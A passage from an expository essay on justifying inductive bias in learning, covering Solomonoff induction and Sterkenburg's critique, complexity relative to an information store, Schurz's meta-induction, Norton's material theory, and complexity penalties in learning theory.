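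The other claim is that Solomonoff's method is a gold standard that practical learners should approximate. This advice excludes nothing, because any method that runs on a computer counts as an approximation, given a suitable language and time limit. The advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He adds a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders can't say both that approximation deals with the problem of running the method and that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, because two approximations may never agree, however much data they receive.

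Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to neural networks. He finds it interesting, and possibly significant, that random networks favor functions that a standard compression program can shorten. But he regards this as one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits, because they can't infer that from its resemblance to Solomonoff's method.

### Simplicity relative to available information

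Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning. When others explain successful learning by the low complexity of real data, Ebtekar and colleagues ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They propose measuring complexity relative to everything the learner can already look up, which they call its information vantage point.

They illustrate the idea with ways of pointing to the text of *Hamlet*. One could give the reader the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it or, if the reader knows where to find a copy, just the title. The more the reader already has, the shorter the pointer can be. In the formal version, Solomonoff's programs can read from a store of information, such as a snapshot of the internet. A program that downloads a large language model and predicts with it is then short, even though the model is enormous.

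Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this learner's total loss exceeds that of any other predictor by at most a constant plus the amount of information the other predictor's code reveals about the data beyond what is in the store. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so another predictor can do much better only if its code already contained some. The older guarantee allowed an extra loss as large as the other predictor's whole program, even if most of that program was random digits unrelated to the data.

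This gives us a reason to prefer f₁. A simple program could settle on f₁ after the first observation. A program for f₂, written in the ordinary way, has to contain the numbers 4, 8 and 11. There are 969 ways to choose three numbers out of 19, so specifying them takes about ten bits. If the two programs are otherwise equally long, f₂ starts with about a thousandth of the weight of f₁.

A larger store is not always better. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. It would be useless as a store because directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book itself.

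This learner is no easier to run than Solomonoff's, and Sterkenburg's objection that approximations lose the guarantee applies to it too. The store may also be misleading. If every book in it described emeralds as grue, "grue" would be the accessible word, and the theorem would still hold for a reader who expected the next emerald to be blue. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than their learner, not that it will predict accurately. They also had to choose which alternatives count as realistic. An engineer could in principle have typed in the correct answers by luck, so they compare their learner only with predictors that the engineer could reach through a short program.

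### Following the methods with the best record

The emphasis on accessible methods comes from Gerhard Schurz, who developed an older idea of Hans Reichenbach's. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but he hoped to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. His version concerned a rule for estimating long-run frequencies, and it convinced few philosophers.

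Schurz applies the idea one level up, to the choice among methods of prediction. His "meta-inductivist" records how well every accessible method has predicted, including non-inductive methods such as a fortune-teller's, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to the methods with better records.

The inequality behind Solomonoff's guarantee also applies to a simple version of this policy. With N methods and equal starting weights, the combined forecast loses at most log₂N bits more than the best method. For example, suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 80% every day, another gives it 40%, and it rains five days in a row. The first forecaster's weight rises from 1/2 to 32/33. By then the combined forecast has lost 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for the better forecaster and 6.6 for the worse one. Its loss can never exceed the better forecaster's by more than one bit,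 whatever the weather. With 1,000 methods the limit is about ten bits, which is negligible over 10,000 predictions.

The proof avoids Hume's circle because it assumes nothing about the weather. Schurz then observes that the inductive methods of science have so far predicted better than their rivals, so a meta-inductivist should follow them. The theorem supports this policy of following the past record without assuming that nature is uniform.

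However, the guarantee is only relative to the accessible methods, so if none of them predicts well, the meta-inductivist will not either. It also limits only the total loss over many predictions, so the next prediction may still be bad. And it supports following induction only as long as induction has the best record.

Goodman's riddle raises a further difficulty. A forecaster who expects green emeralds and one who expects grue emeralds have identical records until t. If they started with equal weights, the meta-inductivist will think the first emerald after t is as likely to be blue as green. That mistake adds only one bit of loss, but one can invent a similar rival for every date. To avoid this, the meta-inductivist would have to exclude such forecasters or give them less weight from the start, and their identical records give no reason to do either. The policy does deal with f₂ as it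 arose in the example, because its inventors constructed f₂ after seeing the data, so it has no record of predictions.

### Local facts

John Norton denies that there are general rules of induction to justify. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he quotes John Stuart Mill's question of why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a great many are not. For example, a chemist can measure the melting points of a few samples of a pure element and draw a conclusion about all samples of it, but can infer little about waxes in general from a few samples of wax. The two inferences have the same form but rest on different facts, since samples of an element are alike in melting point and waxes are mixtures of many kinds.

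According to Norton's "material theory", facts of this kind justify inductive inferences, and each does so only in its own domain. Hume's problem is how to justify a universal rule of induction, so Norton argues that it can't arise if there is no such rule. The theory fits much of what designers do. A molecule's energy does not change when the molecule turns, and this fact justifies using a network with that symmetry, but it doesn't justify any assumption about handwritten digits. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, the theory implies that no prediction for f(0) is justified until someone learns where the numbers came from.

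Critics reply that the problem returns. The chemist must have learned from experience that samples of an element are alike, and that inference needs a licensing fact of its own. Norton answers three versions of this charge:

1. **The facts would have to become more and more general without end.** Norton replies that support in a mature science runs in all directions, and that a fact need not rest on a more general one.
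2. **Inquiry could never begin, because the first inference would need a fact that nobody has established.** Norton replies that scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and find support for it later.
3. **The chains of support will eventually form circles.** Norton accepts that they do. He regards a circle as harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the conclusions undetermined, and he thinks that ordinary scientific work corrects both.

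According to Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons*, the regress is supposed to end because facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. This explains why an inference can be reliable even if nobody can defend it, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two biases without knowing which of the possible facts holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton escapes the regress, though they see an advantage in his local view, because researchers question particular assumptions but rarely question the uniformity of nature. Henderson mentions a further dispute over whether the theory can do without general rules.

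### Knowledge or policy?

Norton treats a bias as knowledge, so whether it is good depends on whether the facts it relies on are true. The bias in Solomonoff's method also counts as knowledge if we defend it because nature is computable. If we defend it instead because no runnable rival does much better, it is a policy, and we judge it by its guarantees. Schurz's proposal and that of Ebtekar and colleagues are also policies, although the store of information may contain much knowledge.

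Norton and Sterkenburg disagree about what justifies a preference for simplicity. Norton sees scientists' preference for simple curves when fitting data as a stand-in for facts about the domain, such as which families of curves correspond to the more probable processes. Sterkenburg argues in a 2026 paper that the preference can also be a sound method whether or not the world is simple. He considers a learner with a very rich hypothesis space, such as all polynomial boundaries, which has an infinite VC dimension. The learner divides this space into a sequence of smaller ones with growing VC dimensions. It then minimizes the training error plus a penalty that is larger for rules that appear only in the later spaces.

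For this procedure, one can prove limits on how far the chosen rule's true error is likely to exceed its training error and the error of the best rule in the whole space. The second limit depends on where in the sequence the best rule lies. Sterkenburg proves that minimizing training error alone cannot provide such a guarantee in a space with an infinite VC dimension. He has no proof that every method with these guarantees must penalize complexity, but he finds it hard to imagine one that does not. The guarantees hold even if the truth is complicated. He quotes Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy "cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid.'"

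The argument supports having some order of preference, but not any particular one. Most people would order polynomials by degree, but the theorem also covers any other order the learner fixes before seeing the data. The guarantee is stronger if the best rule comes early in the order, and whether it does is an empirical question. One learner could put the 361 straight lines first and the 361 cubics that include f₂ second, and another could do the reverse. Both policies would be sound and have equally strong guarantees, but the learners would predict different values for f(0), and at most one would be right.
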